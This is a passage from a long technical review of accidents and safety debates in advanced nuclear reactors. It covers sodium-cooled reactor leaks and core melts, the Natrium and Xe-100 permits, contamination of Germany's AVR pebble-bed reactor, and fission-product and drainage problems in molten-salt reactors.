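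The sodium leaked out through a temperature sensor. The sensor's wires ran inside a steel sheath that projected into the pipe and narrowed abruptly to a tip 15 cm long and 1 cm thick. Sodium flowing past the tip formed symmetric pairs of vortices, which shook the tip until it broke from fatigue. The designers had applied an American standard meant to prevent such vibration but, as Olivier and colleagues explain, had not allowed for the sharp change in thickness.

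The fire burned holes in a ventilation duct and a steel walkway. It left a heap of sodium oxide 3 metres across on the steel floor liner and spread sodium compounds through neighbouring rooms. An auxiliary system kept the core cool. The leak was in the intermediate circuit, so no radioactivity reached the workers or the public.

The operator, the semi-governmental Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), then tried to hide how bad the damage was, according to The Japan Times' *Monju touts safety campaign in restart bid* (2000). Staff had filmed the room at 2 a.m., about six hours after the leak began. According to an account of a later court hearing, translated in Global Voices' *Japan* (2008), a copy reached the head office that evening and employees watched it. PNC still withheld the footage. The disclosure of the footage, and of the false statements PNC had made to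 conceal it, strengthened demands to close the reactor.

BN-600 was running again 17 days after its 1993 leak, but Monju did not restart until May 2010, more than 14 years after its own leak. Monju's engineers found weaknesses, including slow drainage and poor leak monitoring, but these alone don't explain such a long delay. The concealment turned a repairable fault into a dispute about whether the operator could be trusted. In August 2010, a heavy machine fell into the vessel during refuelling, which kept the reactor from running again. JAEA, its later operator, confirms that it never reached full power. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, expects the decommissioning to take about three decades.

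### Sodium and water in the steam generators

The worst reactions between sodium and water happened at BN-350, a Soviet reactor in what is now Kazakhstan, and at Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor (PFR) at Dounreay in Scotland. Sauvage classes three as violent: two at BN-350, in October 1973 and February 1975, and one at PFR in February 1987. The manufacturer of BN-350's evaporators had cold-pressed the tube ends, which probably left tiny cracks. After one large leak, staff failed to shut off the water completely or drain all the sodium. The sodium and water kept reacting, and about five hours later the caustic products and the heat opened a hole in a drain pipe.

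PFR had 37 smaller leaks in its first ten years, nearly all in its evaporators. Each began at a weld between a tube and the plate that held it, and left caustic residue that cracked more welds. Before 1984 the plant never produced more than 12 percent of its possible annual output. Engineers stopped the evaporator leaks by fitting 3,000 sleeves over the faulty welds.

A different kind of accident happened on 27 February 1987, after vibration had worn through one tube in a superheater, a unit that heats steam further. The leak grew until 0.5 to 1 kg of steam a second was entering the sodium, enough for the reaction to produce 4.5 to 9 MW of heat. The plant tripped automatically, and valves shut off the steam. But the steam had been cooling the other tubes from inside. Without it, the reaction outside heated them to more than 1,300°C, and another 39 burst within about eight seconds.

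The accident at PFR was far outside what its designers had planned for. Safety analysts had assumed that one tube would break completely, and afterwards they changed the assumption to 40 tubes within ten seconds. The pressure at the intermediate heat exchanger stayed below about 10 bar, well within its design limit, so the barrier to the radioactive sodium held.

Phénix had five small sodium-water reactions and BN-600 had 12, only one of which shut down the whole plant. BN-600's steam generators consist of many separate modules, so operators could isolate a faulty one while the others kept running. At all four reactors, the water reacted with sodium from the intermediate circuit, which holds no fuel or fission products, so these reactions exposed the public to no significant radiation.

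### The Superphénix storage drum

The largest spill by volume caused no fire. At Superphénix, used fuel was meant to cool in a sodium-filled drum before being moved to a water pool. On 8 March 1987 a detector signalled a leak from the drum, but a local check did not confirm it. Operators did not compare sodium levels until 31 March, when they concluded that 20 cubic metres of sodium, or roughly 18 tonnes, lay between the drum and its outer vessel.

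The outer vessel held all the sodium that leaked from the fuel storage drum, and no radioactivity reached the public. The sodium leaked through a crack about 60 cm long beside a weld, and engineers later found cracks several metres long elsewhere in the drum. They blamed a combination of hydrogen, stress and a steel unsuited to permanent contact with sodium. The reactor itself was undamaged but stood idle for 20 months. The operator then stopped storing used fuel in the drum and left the fuel in the reactor until its decay heat had fallen.

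Superphénix lost more than ten further months of operation after a torn membrane let air into the gas above its sodium in 1990. The reactor ran outside its permitted limits for three days before operators shut it down. In 1956 Rickover, who had tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine, called such reactors "susceptible to prolonged shutdown as a result of even minor malfunctions". After reviewing six national programmes in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010) find that verdict hard to dispute. The leaks and shutdowns are stronger evidence that sodium-cooled reactors are unreliable than that they endanger the public.

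### Three cores that melted

Fuel melted in three early American reactors that used liquid-metal coolant. The first was EBR-I, a very small fast reactor in Idaho cooled by a sodium-potassium alloy. In November 1955 its operators stopped the coolant flow without inserting the control rods, to see how the core would respond. Power rose too fast for them to stop it in time, and about half the core melted. Later experiments showed that the fuel rods had bowed inwards as they heated, which moved the fuel closer together and strengthened the chain reaction. The accident released no significant radioactivity to the public.

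The Sodium Reactor Experiment, near Los Angeles, used sodium as coolant but graphite as moderator, so it was not a sodium-cooled fast reactor. In July 1959 an organic fluid that cooled a pump seal leaked into the sodium and broke down into tarry debris, which blocked coolant channels. The blockages damaged 13 of the 43 fuel elements, some by melting. The operators had kept running the reactor on and off for about two weeks despite signs of trouble. They later vented radioactive gas into the air, and experts still dispute how much iodine and caesium escaped with it.

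In October 1966, a zirconium plate came loose below the core of Fermi 1, near Detroit, and the coolant flow carried it against the inlets of the fuel assemblies. The plate blocked the coolant, and fuel melted in two assemblies. Designers had added such plates late in the project to help keep molten fuel from collecting in a dangerous mass. Radioactivity reached the containment building, but no harmful amount reached the public.

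Later designers gave each assembly several inlets around its sides, so that one loose plate could not cover them all. Blockages still occurred, but with milder results. In January 1986, instruments at Superphénix showed that one assembly was running unusually hot. The manufacturer had left a rubber plug in the assembly's foot. Operators stopped the reactor and removed the assembly. At PFR in June 1991, up to 17 litres of pump oil entered the primary sodium, much as the organic fluid had in 1959. Filters caught the debris, but outlet temperatures rose at some assemblies, and the plant stayed shut for 18 months.

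### The void coefficient and the core-disruptive accident

A blocked assembly damages fuel locally. Designers of large SFRs have worried more about an accident in which loss of sodium speeds up the chain reaction throughout the core. Three effects compete when sodium boils or drains away:

$$\Delta\rho_{\text{void}} = \Delta\rho_{\text{faster neutrons}} + \Delta\rho_{\text{less absorption}} - \Delta\rho_{\text{more escape}}$$

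Here $\Delta\rho$ is the change in reactivity, and each term on the right is a positive quantity. Sodium slows neutrons slightly, so they stay faster without it. Faster neutrons release more new neutrons when they split plutonium, and they also split more uranium-238. The few neutrons that the lost sodium would have absorbed also become available to the chain reaction. But with less sodium to scatter neutrons back into the fuel, more of them escape.

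Whether boiling sodium raises or lowers power depends largely on the size of the core. The fraction of neutrons that escape is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the core's dimensions. Near the edge of a core, or throughout a very small one, boiling lets enough extra neutrons escape to reduce power. At the centre of a large core, few neutrons can escape, so boiling increases power. In a large plutonium-fuelled core, the total effect can reach several dollars of reactivity, well above the one dollar at which power runs away.

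Melting can make an accident worse in a sodium-cooled fast reactor, because the core needs no moderator and its fuel becomes more reactive if it moves closer together. LWR fuel needs water between the rods to sustain a chain reaction, so the reaction stops if the fuel forms a compact mass without water. In the feared core-disruptive accident, the pumps stop and the control rods fail to go in. The sodium boils, power surges and the fuel melts. If the molten fuel then collects in a compact mass, a second surge could vaporize some of it. The expanding vapour would drive sodium up against the vessel lid and might force sodium and radioactive material out through the seals.

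No power reactor has had such an accident, but operators have seen changes in reactivity they could not explain. At India's Fast Breeder Test Reactor, engineers spent a total of about 12 months investigating two small transients from 1994 and 1995. They examined gas bubbles, oil, moving fuel and control rods as possible causes, and ended without an explanation. Phénix had three reactivity incidents in 1989 and 1990. Both reactors survived, but unexplained changes are troubling in a design whose safety depends on knowing how the core will react.

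Designers can make the core small or flat, so that more neutrons escape when the sodium boils. They can also use metal fuel, which stays cooler than oxide and, as the EBR-II tests showed, lets expansion shut down the chain reaction before the sodium boils. Metal fuel also melts at a much lower temperature than oxide, so designers expect it to flow out of the middle of the core before a violent surge can build up.

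These choices are not enough by themselves. EBR-I had a tiny core and metal fuel, yet half the core melted because the rods bent the wrong way. EBR-II's designers controlled that movement, and its tests succeeded. A new SFR needs its own evidence that its fuel assemblies will bend and spread in the safe direction.

### The dispute over Natrium

Natrium, which TerraPower is developing with GE Vernova Hitachi, is the most prominent attempt to apply these lessons at commercial scale. The reactor holds its metal-fuelled core in a pool of sodium and will produce 840 MW of heat, more than 13 times as much as EBR-II. Its intermediate sodium heats molten salt instead of water. The salt goes to a separate part of the plant, where it can be stored and used to raise electrical output temporarily from 345 to 500 MW. The design replaces the kind of sodium-heated steam generator that caused so much trouble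 at PFR with an untried sodium-to-salt heat exchanger.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, supported a construction permit for TerraPower's plant in a November 2025 letter, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*. It noted that the plant has two different ways to trigger a scram and two passive ways to remove decay heat by natural circulation of sodium and air. TerraPower's safety case relies on neither electricity nor operators for a safe shutdown.

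The advisers also listed many things TerraPower must still prove before it can get an operating licence. It must confirm that natural circulation works as calculated and that nothing will block the long air passages, and it must supply better models of sodium fires. The advisers called the sodium-salt heat exchanger one of the least mature parts of the plant. They also asked TerraPower to quantify the margin against a net positive reactivity coefficient, the effect that destroyed EBR-I's core, because the calculation depends on how the fuel rods deform within the structure that restrains them.

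TerraPower intends to show that a core-disruptive accident is too improbable to design for, and will not analyse its consequences as part of the design. Its accident analysis assumes that no more than one control rod will withdraw by mistake. An interlock prevents more from moving, but TerraPower has not classed it as safety equipment, and the committee agreed that this classification should be reconsidered. The method behind the safety case sets no dose limit for accident sequences expected less than once in two million years. TerraPower has promised to examine sequences as rare as once in ten million years, and any that would cause a 30-day dose above 1,000 rem at the site boundary. The safety case therefore depends on estimates of very rare failures in a plant that no one has yet operated.

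The most disputed issue is containment. Natrium would be the first SFR to use a functional containment. Its barriers have leakage limits, but these are looser than in earlier SFRs, and some of the outer barriers are not safety-grade. TerraPower argues that little would push radioactive material out, because the sodium is at low pressure and stays far below its boiling point. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expects the overall design to be less risky than earlier SFRs, subject to the final analyses.

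Lyman rejects that reasoning in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025). He calls the plant a "Cowboy Chernobyl" because, in his view, its power could rise rapidly and it has no real containment building. He also quotes the NRC staff admitting that they had not reached a final judgment on the functional containment. He argues that if they later find it inadequate, adding a proper containment to a partly built plant would be impractical.

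The comparison with Chernobyl goes too far. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes Natrium's combined feedback as negative when fuel and coolant heat up, whereas Chernobyl's power rose when its water boiled. Lyman's point about timing is much stronger. The decision to omit a conventional containment comes before the analysis meant to rule out a core-disruptive accident, and the containment would matter most if TerraPower is wrong about that accident. Lyman had already stressed in 2021 that regulators need to decide how much extra protection to require for designs with little operating experience.

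Critics also blame political pressure for the speed of the review. E&E News' *Nuclear startup TerraPower is moving fast. Some say too fast* reports that President Trump set 18-month deadlines for such decisions and that Department of Energy officials pressed the NRC to speed up. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, about nine months ahead of the original schedule. The NRC (2026) authorized the construction permit on 4 March and described its review as rigorous and independent. Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reports that construction officially began in April, although TerraPower had started non-nuclear work in 2024. TerraPower still needs a separate operating licence.

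British regulators began their own assessment of Natrium in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026). The first step sets the scope and plan of work and does not judge the design. The process aims to find safety problems before anyone commits to building a reactor, so regulators could examine the containment while TerraPower can still change it for British plants.

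## Did gas-cooled reactors with coated fuel keep their radioactivity in?

HTGR designers, like Natrium's, want to do without a leak-tight containment building and rely mainly on the fuel's coatings instead. Germany tested coated fuel for 21 years in the AVR, the pebble-bed reactor at Jülich. So much caesium and strontium collected in the cooling circuit that engineers could not take the reactor vessel apart. Engineers still disagree about the cause, and therefore about whether newer fuel would prevent such contamination.

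### How the coatings hold fission products

A TRISO particle has a uranium kernel about half a millimetre wide. A porous carbon layer around the kernel gives fission gases room to collect. Three more layers surround that one, first dense carbon, then silicon carbide, then dense carbon again. The silicon carbide is the strongest barrier, though it is only about 35 micrometres thick. BISO, an older type of particle, had only carbon layers. Each of the AVR's pebbles was 6 cm across and usually held 10,000 to 40,000 particles.

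Fission products can escape through a cracked or badly made coating, or come from traces of uranium that manufacturers left in the graphite outside the particles. At high temperatures, caesium, strontium and silver also diffuse slowly through coatings without defects. In *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation* (2008), Rainer Moormann, a researcher at the Jülich research centre, calls this an unresolved weakness of HTGRs. HTGR coatings get hot enough for this diffusion, but LWR cladding stays below 600°C, which is too cool for it, even though the centre of a fuel pellet can reach 2,500°C.

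The time a metal needs to work its way through a layer is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{d^2}{6D}$$

where $d$ is the thickness of the layer and $D$ the diffusion coefficient, which increases steeply with temperature. A layer twice as thick therefore delays the metal four times as long. Küppers, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Der Versuchsreaktor AVR*, the report of an outside expert group, describe a proposal by Moormann and two others to seal each whole pebble in 5 mm of silicon carbide. That is 143 times the thickness of a particle's own layer, so by this formula it would delay caesium about 20,000 times as long.

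Küppers and colleagues also reviewed the heating tests on which designers based their limit of about 1,600°C for the fuel in an accident. In 1986 Jülich researchers reported that intact modern pebbles released a negligible amount of caesium at 1,600°C. But pebbles with one kind of TRISO particle had lost 1.5 percent of their caesium after 1,000 hours, and in another experiment the release rose steeply after 200 hours. The researchers considered heating of up to 100 hours relevant to an accident, so these results leave some margin.

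The fuel's earlier operating temperature also matters. For a 2010 doctoral thesis, D. Freis heated six TRISO pebbles that had already produced a lot of energy in test reactors. The ones that had run at about 900°C easily withstood 1,700°C. Those that had run at about 1,250°C held caesium poorly at 1,600°C and above. Freis concluded that fuel should stay below 1,000°C in normal operation, and considered it acceptable for helium to leave the core at about 750°C. The HTR-PM and the American Xe-100 are both designed for outlet temperatures of about 750°C, while the AVR's reached 990°C.

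### Graphite dust

Fission products that leave the fuel settle out of the helium soon afterward. Most end up on metal surfaces, especially in the steam generator, and accumulate there for the life of the plant. In a pebble-bed reactor they also stick to dust.

Pebbles produce dust by rubbing against each other and against the machinery that moves them. The AVR's designers expected little friction because graphite is a well-known lubricant. But researchers had discovered in 1948 that graphite is slippery only when moisture or, to a lesser extent, oxygen is present, and an HTGR has to keep both out. According to Moormann's article for Nuclear Engineering International, friction under these dry conditions is four times the normal level and wear is up to 10,000 times the normal level. Engineers had tested pebble flow only under low-friction conditions.

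The AVR produced about 5 kg of dust a year, or roughly 100 kg over its life, according to Moormann's *Fission Product Transport and Source Terms in HTRs* (2008). The grains were about a thousandth of a millimetre across. They absorbed caesium well because the binder in the pebbles had never fully turned into graphite, and such binder absorbs more than 100 times as much caesium as graphite. This helps the pebbles hold caesium, but makes the dust more radioactive once the binder rubs off. In *HTGR Dust Safety Issues and Needs for Research and Development* (2011), Humrickhouse expects far less dust in reactors with fixed fuel blocks.

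It is less clear how much of the AVR's contamination was on dust. Moormann describes the caesium and strontium as dust-bound, but Küppers and colleagues estimate that on average only about 10 percent of the released caesium was on dust. Moormann's analysis of the measurements also suggests that caesium left the core as single atoms or molecules and was on dust only in the cooler part of the circuit.

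### The AVR's overheated core

In a 2008 re-evaluation published by the Jülich centre itself, Moormann estimated that the cooling circuit had collected caesium and strontium equal to several percent of the amount in a full core. Relative to the reactor's power, that was more than 100,000 times the contamination in German pressurized water reactors, where a treatment system continuously removes fission products from the water. He adds in *AVR prototype pebble bed reactor* (2009) that no nuclear installation without a severe accident had more strontium contamination.

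He blamed mainly the temperature of the core. Moving pebbles would have destroyed ordinary thermometers, so the operators relied on calculations. For helium leaving at 950°C, these had originally given a maximum of about 1,070°C at the surface of the pebbles. In September 1986 the operators began feeding in 190 monitor pebbles, each with wires that melted at known temperatures up to 1,280°C. About a quarter of them were still in the core when the reactor closed. The rest gave these results:

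| Highest temperature recorded | Monitor pebbles in the inner core | Monitor pebbles in the outer core |
|---|---|---|
| 920–1,072°C | 35% | 0% |
| 1,073–1,280°C | 58% | 69% |
| Above 1,280°C | 7% | 31% |

Every pebble from the outer core, where the operators put the fresh fuel, had been hotter than the original calculated maximum. All the wires had melted in nearly a third of them, so nobody knows the true peak temperature. Moormann's rough estimate was 1,380 to 1,420°C.

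The first alarming results took 15 months to arrive. The operators then cut the helium temperature sharply, and the AVR closed permanently at the end of 1988. Moormann disputed supporters' frequent claim that the AVR had proved a pebble bed could safely supply industry with heat at 950°C. He argued that the operators would never have run it so hot had they known the core temperatures.

The contamination made the AVR much harder to dismantle. Workers filled the vessel with lightweight concrete to fix the dust in place. The plan was to keep the whole 2,000-tonne block in storage elsewhere for at least 30 to 60 years, pending a decision on what to do with it.

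### Bad fuel or a hot core?

HTGR supporters, including the AVR's operating company and researchers at Jülich, blamed the fuel. The AVR tested 15 fuel variants, and the early ones were poor. Manufacturers had left a lot of uranium in the graphite, and BISO coatings held metals badly. One batch of 2,400 pebbles, GLE-1, had many broken particles. After better fuel began to arrive in 1981, radioactivity in the helium stopped rising.

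Supporters also had reasons to think the overheating was specific to the AVR. Its operators had loaded too much fissile material into the outer core, and some helium bypassed the pebbles through channels and gaps in the surrounding structures. One analysis found that three such bypasses could raise gas temperatures by 44, 92 and 15°C, or about 150°C together. However, the hottest monitor pebbles had exceeded the calculated maximum by more than 200°C.

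Moormann thought the pebble bed itself might have caused the AVR's hot regions. These regions were patchy, whereas a bypass around the core should heat all of it fairly evenly, and the pattern of hot gas above them shifted about as fast as pebbles rearrange. Randomly packed pebbles fill about 60 percent of the space and the tightest packing fills 74 percent, so a tightly packed cluster would contain almost a quarter more fuel in the same volume and let less helium through.

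Moormann also had evidence against the fuel explanation. An American HTGR at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, had used the same type of early fuel without a significant release of strontium. At the AVR, the release of fission products rose 100- to 1,000-fold after February 1974, when the operators raised the helium temperature from 850 to 950°C. They had loaded the faulty GLE-1 batch at about the same time, but Moormann calculated that it could account for only 10 to 30 percent of the rise in caesium.

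In 2011 the Jülich centre and the operating company asked Küppers and three other outside experts to examine the reactor's history. The group confirmed that parts of the core had been much hotter than calculated. It estimated from the monitor pebbles that about 15 percent of the core was affected. It could not trace the high temperatures to any one cause, thought that several had combined, and did not rule out tight packing of the pebbles.

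Küppers and colleagues called the supporters' explanation of the contamination too categorical because it ignored evidence that metals diffuse through intact TRISO coatings. They thought the cause was probably overheating, at least in combination with the fragile early fuel, but they did not consider this proved and could not determine how much radioactivity had escaped. Moormann agreed that better fuel would have helped. He estimated that an AVR that had used only modern TRISO fuel would have had 10 to 30 times less strontium in its circuit, with smaller reductions for caesium and silver.

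The group could not understand why the operators had sent in no monitor pebbles between 1972 and 1986. Staff notes from 1977 already mentioned overheating. In early 1976 the helium had run at more than 980°C, above the permitted 950°C, because some thermometers had failed and the operators had miscalculated the temperature. The operators also reported only 48 incidents in 21 years, 44 of them in the lowest categories. Küppers and colleagues could only guess at the reasons, but suggested that one was the staff's belief that the AVR was inherently safe.

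### The water leak of 1978

One of the incidents in the lowest category let about 27 tonnes of water into the reactor. The AVR's steam generator sat above the core in the same vessel, so water from a broken tube could run down into the pebbles. Earlier in 1978 the staff had dealt with three leaks of less than 10 kg each by warming the core to drive off the moisture. To restart the reactor for this heating, they had changed the range of the moisture sensors, which stopped the sensors from triggering an automatic shutdown.

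On 13 May the staff shut the reactor down to repair a valve controller, and the moisture rose again. They changed the sensors once more and restarted the reactor on 16 May at 10 MW and 500°C to dry it out. Water was leaking through a hole of 1 to 3 square millimetres in a steam generator tube. On 18 May the staff found water in a container for broken pebbles, but they concluded from its chemistry that it came from somewhere other than the steam generator. They gave up the drying a day later, when about 5,000 pebbles were under water. The regulator told the company that it had changed how it ran the reactor without permission, and did not allow a restart until April 1980.

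Jülich's own early account, *Information from the Water Ingress Accident on AVR* (Ashworth, 1979), was milder and describes the core as shut down while the water passed through it. This conflicts with the 10 MW that Küppers and colleagues report, because the decay heat formula gives less than 0.2 MW three days after shutdown.

The leak did not damage the structure of the fuel or the core. A larger leak into a hotter core could have been much worse, because steam reacts with hot graphite to produce two gases that burn in air:

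$$\mathrm{C + H_2O \rightarrow CO + H_2}$$

The production of this gas increases exponentially with temperature, so the amount produced in a core at 500°C is a poor basis for estimating the amount in a core with regions above 1,280°C. Water can also strengthen the chain reaction. In a 1976 calculation for the AVR, reactivity rose until the core contained about 250 kg of water. Beyond that, the water absorbed more neutrons, and above 700 kg it weakened the reaction overall.

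In 1988 the physicist Jochen Benecke calculated for the state government that a large flood in the core could cause a power surge that released 1 to 10 gigajoules and destroyed the reactor vessel. The AVR took between 22 seconds and about four minutes to produce that much heat at full power. Benecke called his scenarios thought experiments, and Küppers and colleagues could not check his assumptions. They also found no document that refuted him and no analysis of how the overheated core would have responded to a flood. Moormann advised never putting a steam generator above the core, and the HTR-PM's layout follows that advice.

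Ashworth used the leaked water to work out what steam does to a contaminated circuit. The water contained none of the fission products that would have come directly from broken particles, so he concluded that most of the iodine, and probably the caesium, had come off dust and metal surfaces. He roughly estimated that the water had removed 14 percent of the iodine in the circuit and 9 percent of the caesium. An American study of HTGR accidents had assumed that steam would remove nothing. When Ashworth assumed 15 percent removal instead, the thyroid dose in one of the study's accidents rose from 1 rem to 15 rem.

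Some strontium from the AVR probably leaked into the ground with this water, and nobody noticed for about 20 years. Küppers and colleagues found no sign that people nearby had received a significant dose.

### Is a leak-tight building necessary?

The AVR had a gas-tight containment, but later designs for small HTGRs lack one. Their safety case relies on the fuel to retain fission products. Intact particles are calculated to hold about 99.9 percent of the fission products in a modern core, and a loss of cooling should not make them hot enough to leak much. The helium also escapes long before the core reaches its highest temperature. By then, very little gas is flowing to carry fission products away, and filters can handle it.

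Moormann accepts much of this argument but worries more about the fission products that left the fuel during normal operation. If a large pipe breaks, helium rushes out and lifts radioactive dust from the surfaces it passes. A building that is not gas-tight lets out the helium and some of the dust, even when every fuel particle is intact.

He illustrates the problem with a German design for a 200 MW pebble-bed reactor. Up to one thousandth of the fission products might be outside sound particles, while German rules would allow a release of only about one ten-millionth of the caesium in an accident the plant is designed to withstand. The share of the loose caesium that could leave is then

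$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-4}$$

or one part in 10,000. For strontium and iodine the limit is ten times stricter. Much of the loose material would stay in the graphite or stuck to metal, but the plant would have to retain nearly all of it.

Engineers do not know how much dust would come loose. Humrickhouse drew on a meeting of about 40 specialists, who wanted more research on how dust takes up fission products and on the carbon crust that can form inside coolant pipes. An earlier expert panel had rated dust as highly important for safety, but rated knowledge of how it forms and absorbs fission products as medium at best. Without that knowledge, designers cannot show convincingly that a vented building is good enough.

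Moormann also argues that the mass of graphite that protects an HTGR from a meltdown is expensive, and that designers recover some of the cost by leaving out the containment building, which gives up part of the safety they gained. The building could also be needed if air entered the reactor and the graphite burned. Designers count on having hours or days to stop the air before the fuel is damaged, but radioactive dust around the plant might keep workers away.

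Küppers and colleagues also argue that a plant without a gas-tight containment needs the 1,600°C limit to hold without exception. But the limit depends on how hot the fuel has run, for how long, and how much energy it has produced, and each of these conditions weakens the case for omitting the containment.

The objection is weaker against HTGRs with fixed fuel blocks. They have no pebbles that can rub against each other, and engineers can put instruments in the core. Contamination at Peach Bottom and Fort St. Vrain was well below the level their designers had allowed for.

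### The Xe-100 permit and the new test reactors

On 9 November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 pebble-bed reactors at a Dow chemical complex in Seadrift, Texas. It was the first US permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Each reactor will produce 200 MW of heat for electricity and industrial steam. The review took 18 months, and the plant needs a separate operating licence before anyone can load fuel, according to Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026).

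The Xe-100 will have a functional containment. The NRC lists its barriers as the fuel kernel, the TRISO layers, the graphite material around the particles, and the boundary of the helium circuit. Caesium on loose dust has already passed the first three, and a broken pipe would breach the last. The design's lower temperature should leave much less caesium in the circuit than the AVR had. But Moormann estimated that even at 700°C, an HTGR would have about 1,000 times as much caesium in its circuit as a pressurized water reactor of the same power. The dose from an accident also depends on how much of that caesium gets out, and the owners will need a convincing answer to that question for the operating licence.

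Tests of the Xe-100's fuel are not finished either. The U.S. Department of Energy's *TRISO-X Receives NRC Special Nuclear Material License for Advanced Fuel Fabrication Facility* reports that Idaho National Laboratory was still irradiating the fuel at various powers and temperatures when the NRC licensed the factory that will make it. Such tests can show how well the coatings hold, but not how much dust a full bed of moving pebbles will produce.

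Small test reactors are on a faster schedule. In May 2025 President Trump told the Department of Energy to aim to have at least three operating by 4 July 2026, authorised by the department itself without NRC licences. Some of the companies the department chose, including Valar Atomics and Radiant, use TRISO fuel and helium coolant. The department both promotes these reactors and approves their safety, roles that Congress separated for commercial plants in 1974. A quick start-up also provides little evidence about contamination, because the big rise in fission products at the AVR came between six and eighteen months after the operators raised the temperature.

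## Does liquid fuel remove the risk of a meltdown or move it?

An MSR's fuel is already a hot liquid, with no pellets, cladding or coated particles to protect, so supporters say it cannot melt down. They add that the salt, like an SFR's sodium, runs near atmospheric pressure, and that in an emergency the fuel can drain by gravity into a cooled tank. But a meltdown is dangerous because it releases fission products from the fuel, and in an MSR some of them leave the fuel continuously during normal operation.

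Most of the operating evidence comes from the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE), an 8 MW test reactor that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 1965 to 1969. Its only predecessor, built for a proposed nuclear-powered aircraft, ran for nine days.

### How fast the fuel must drain

The MSRE's designers put no mechanical valves in the salt pipes. Operators closed the drain line by blowing cool gas over a flattened section of pipe until the salt inside froze (Haubenreich and Engel, *Experience with the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment*, 1970). The fuel salt ran at about 650°C and became completely liquid only above 434°C, so the plug thawed 10 to 15 minutes after operators asked for a drain. A long power cut also drained the reactor, because the cooling gas stopped.

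The drain tanks contained no graphite to slow the neutrons, so the fuel could not sustain a chain reaction there. Steam from water-cooled tubes condensed, and the water ran back by gravity. The tubes could remove up to 100 kW of heat. An 8 MW reactor that has run for a year produces about that much half an hour after shutdown, according to the decay heat formula used earlier.

A large reactor has much less time. The Molten Salt Fast Reactor (MSFR), a French design without graphite, would hold 18 cubic metres of fuel salt at an average of 750°C. If no heat escapes, the salt warms by

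$$\Delta T = \frac{1}{\rho c V}\int_0^t P(t')\,dt'$$

where $P$ is the decay heat and $\rho$, $c$ and $V$ are the salt's density, specific heat and volume. With the values for the MSRE's salt, 18 cubic metres absorb about 83 megajoules per degree. At 3,000 MW, the output of the LWR in the earlier examples, the fuel would produce about 38,000 megajoules of decay heat in the first ten minutes. That would warm the salt by about 450°C, to 1,200°C. The same ten minutes would warm the MSRE's salt by only about 11°C, because the MSRE produced less than a fortieth as much heat per cubic metre.

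Researchers assume that the MSFR's metal structures fail at 1,200°C. Lyman reviews published estimates of the time to reach that temperature, which range from 8 to 22 minutes. An LWR's cladding can start to fail about 30 minutes after cooling stops, but its fuel usually takes several hours to melt. Unless the drain works, an MSR with a compact, powerful core therefore gives its operators less time than an LWR does.

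Once the plug is open, the salt drains quickly. Van den Bergh, in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, calculated that draining through a 3.5-metre pipe would take 80 to 121 seconds and that the salt would not freeze on the way. Opening the plug is the difficult part. According to one study that Lyman cites, a partly melted plug or a blockage of solid salt could increase the draining time from 95 seconds to more than 20 minutes. Another concluded that a plug melted only by decay heat is probably unfeasible. Designers have looked for other sources of heat, and *Design and Melting Behavior of the MSFR Freeze Plug* describes one design in which steel blocks beside the plug store heat in advance.

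The tank must then cool the fuel without power, which engineers are also still working on. *Numerical Assessment of Passive Decay Heat Removal in a Molten Salt Reactor* (Im, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses computer simulation to study this for a drain tank. No one has tested the whole sequence, from loss of cooling to a cooled tank, on a large MSR.

### Radioactive gas outside the core

Solid fuel and its cladding trap most fission products, including gases. In an MSR, xenon and krypton come out of the liquid, and operators remove them because they raise the pressure and weaken the chain reaction. At the MSRE, the fuel pump sprayed some of the salt through helium, which carried the gases away. The helium took about 40 minutes to pass through a first length of pipe, then went through a filter. Charcoal beds then held the xenon for about 90 days and the krypton for about a week, so only stable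 or long-lived gases went up the stack.

Lyman estimates that hundreds of thousands of times more of these gases would leave an MSR's core than that of a similar-sized LWR. He worries most about caesium-137, which caused much of the lasting contamination around Fukushima. Most caesium-137 forms when xenon-137, a gas with a half-life of 3.8 minutes, decays, and any xenon that has already left the salt turns into caesium in the gas system. Developers often reply that caesium stays chemically bound in the salt, but that doesn't apply to caesium that forms outside it. Lyman calculates that in two months, a 1,000 MW power station could send about as much caesium-137 out of its core as Fukushima released into the environment. The station would have to capture and store that caesium.

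Lyman assumes that almost all of the caesium leaves the salt, but in the MSRE most of it seems to have stayed. *Removal of Uranium and Salt from the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment*, by Peretz, Rushton and colleagues, lists the radioactivity of the stored fuel. Its caesium-137 was 84 percent as radioactive as its strontium-90, which fission produces in similar amounts and which decays at a similar rate. This suggests that about a sixth of the caesium had left, probably because much of the xenon-137 decayed to caesium before the helium could remove it. A reactor that strips out gas faster would lose more, and even a sixth is far more than leaves intact LWR fuel. The gas plant therefore needs protection comparable to the core's, and Lyman argues that an accident there could be just as severe.

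Other fission products, metals such as molybdenum and ruthenium, do not dissolve in the salt. In the MSRE, about half of these metals settled on graphite and metal surfaces, and much of the rest entered the gas as a fine smoke. Haubenreich and Engel reported no trouble from this at 8 MW but warned that the deposits' decay heat would matter in a larger reactor. Draining the fuel does not remove that heat source. The deposits also make pumps and heat exchangers too radioactive to approach, so workers at the MSRE repaired this equipment from above with long-handled tools.

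### Corrosion and cracking

The walls of an MSR serve much of the same purpose as cladding in an LWR, so their condition matters more. Metals usually resist corrosion by growing a protective film, but fluoride salt prevents this and slowly draws chromium out of the alloy. The MSRE's designers used Hastelloy-N, a nickel alloy with little chromium. Over three years the chromium in the fuel salt rose from 38 to 85 parts per million, which corresponds to a layer of metal only about 5 micrometres thick. Operators occasionally dipped a beryllium rod into the salt to keep it from becoming corrosive.

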